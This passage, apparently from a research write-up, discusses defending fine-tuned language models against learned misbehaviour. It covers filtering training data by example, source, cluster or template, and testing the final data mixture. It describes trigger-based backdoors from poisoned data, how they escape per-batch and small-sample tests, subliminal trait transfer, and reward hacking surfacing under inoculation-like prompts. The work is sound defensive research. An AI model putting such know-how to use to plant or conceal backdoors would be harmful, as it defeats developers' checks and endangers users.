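Filtering single examples makes sense when each bad example visibly teaches the behaviour and the model did not already have it. Risky financial advice and the preference pairs in OLMo 2 meet both conditions. In such cases a judge or probe can find most of the bad examples, but it has to catch enough of them that the remainder are too few to teach the behaviour. To check whether the model already had the behaviour, the developer can look for it in the starting model, as Rosser and Lee did, or fine-tune on unrelated data and see whether it appears.

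When nothing in the text reveals the trait, a developer has to filter by source. To remove number lists that pass on a preference for cats, the developer needs to know which model wrote them and under what instructions. Clarke and colleagues cite work showing that content filtering alone does not reliably stop subliminal learning. Filtering by source also removes that source's good examples, and it requires records of where each example came from. Xiao and Aranguri could drop four models' responses because the OLMo 2 dataset records which model wrote each one.

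Clusters are a better unit to filter when many examples are interchangeable. Kowal and colleagues clustered the examples in a dataset of extreme opinions by the sparse-autoencoder features they activated, such as a feature for conspiracy theories, then deleted clusters in order of influence. Ranking the clusters with Concept Influence changed the evil score more than ranking them with ordinary influence functions, mainly when they removed 25% to 80% of the data.

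Filtering by group has the drawback of removing a lot of data. With Concept Influence, the most influential fifth of the groups contained about 70% of all the training examples, so deleting them would leave only about 30% of the dataset. Half of the examples were benign, and deleting a group defined by topic will usually remove some of these along with the harmful ones. A developer might use the groups to find related examples and then judge or repair each one, though Kowal and colleagues did not test this.

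Xiao and Aranguri used clustering for a different purpose, to look for behaviours nobody had thought to test. They examined how DPO changed the model's responses to random user prompts. They then compared these changes with the differences between the two responses in random training pairs, and grouped the similarities. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that this method alone would have led them to the formatting trigger, but it could help a developer decide where to look.

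When a behaviour depends on a trigger that comes with the data's source, filtering should remove the markers that the source's examples share. A company might combine data from several teachers whose prompts use different templates. If one teacher has an unwanted trait, its template could become the trigger, with the other teachers' data as the clean contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such templates and tags before mixing the data, but leave testing this to future work. Their experiments give some reason for optimism, because the German backdoor never appeared when they removed the names from both the poisoned and the clean number lists.

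Standardising a marker could do harm if the responses themselves are bad. For example, deleting an inoculation prompt from a set of reward hacks would leave ordinary requests paired with hacks, and the model might learn to hack everywhere. A developer should therefore standardise a marker only if the responses would be acceptable without it. Some markers also can't be removed. If one teacher wrote all of the medical data, the subject identifies the source, and Clarke and colleagues warn that the student might then show the teacher's trait only on medical questions. Having several teachers write responses on each subject would break that link, but it would cost more.

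Filtering out documents, sources or templates does little to prevent an elicited behaviour. If training on code alone makes a model lean liberal, removing any of the other data would not prevent that.

### Testing the final mixture

A developer can miss a backdoor by testing each batch of data separately, even if they fine-tune a model on each batch and check its behaviour. The poisoned and clean number lists in the German experiment would each pass such a test, but fine-tuning on the mixture would still create a backdoor. Approval of a batch therefore holds only for the mixture in which the developer tested it, and adding harmless data later can invalidate it.

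Testing a small sample of the mixture is also unreliable. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones. If a mixture has 5,000 poisoned examples, a 1% sample contains only about 50. A model trained on that sample would probably not show the backdoor, even though the proportions are the same. Small trial runs are useful for behaviours that depend on the share of bad data, but they can miss those that depend on the number of bad examples.

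Testing the full mixture once takes little extra time or money, because the developer has to train that model anyway. If the model fails the test, finding out why can take many more training runs. With ten sources of data, leaving out each source in turn takes ten more runs, leaving out each pair takes another 45, and trying every combination would take 1,024. Repeating each run with three seeds triples these numbers. Rosser and Lee found that retraining, even on a shortened training set, took more time and money than all of their scoring methods.

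Methods that take less compute can reduce the number of combinations worth trying. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted from the preference data alone how DPO would change OLMo 3's values, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* similarly inspects preference data for unwanted concepts before training. These methods can help identify which sources to investigate, but with a correlation of that size, many of the actual changes could differ from the predictions, so the trained model still needs to be tested.

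The test has to include possible triggers, since the German-speaking model behaved normally for everyone except Michael. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can collect candidates from the training data, such as recurring names, templates and system prompts. Testing 50 candidates on 44 questions, with ten answers to each, takes 22,000 answers, which is far less work than retraining a large model many times. The candidates may not have to be exact. Clarke and colleagues gave their reward-hacking model a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention reward hacking. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time under this prompt, compared with 15.7% under the original. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time under the similar prompt.
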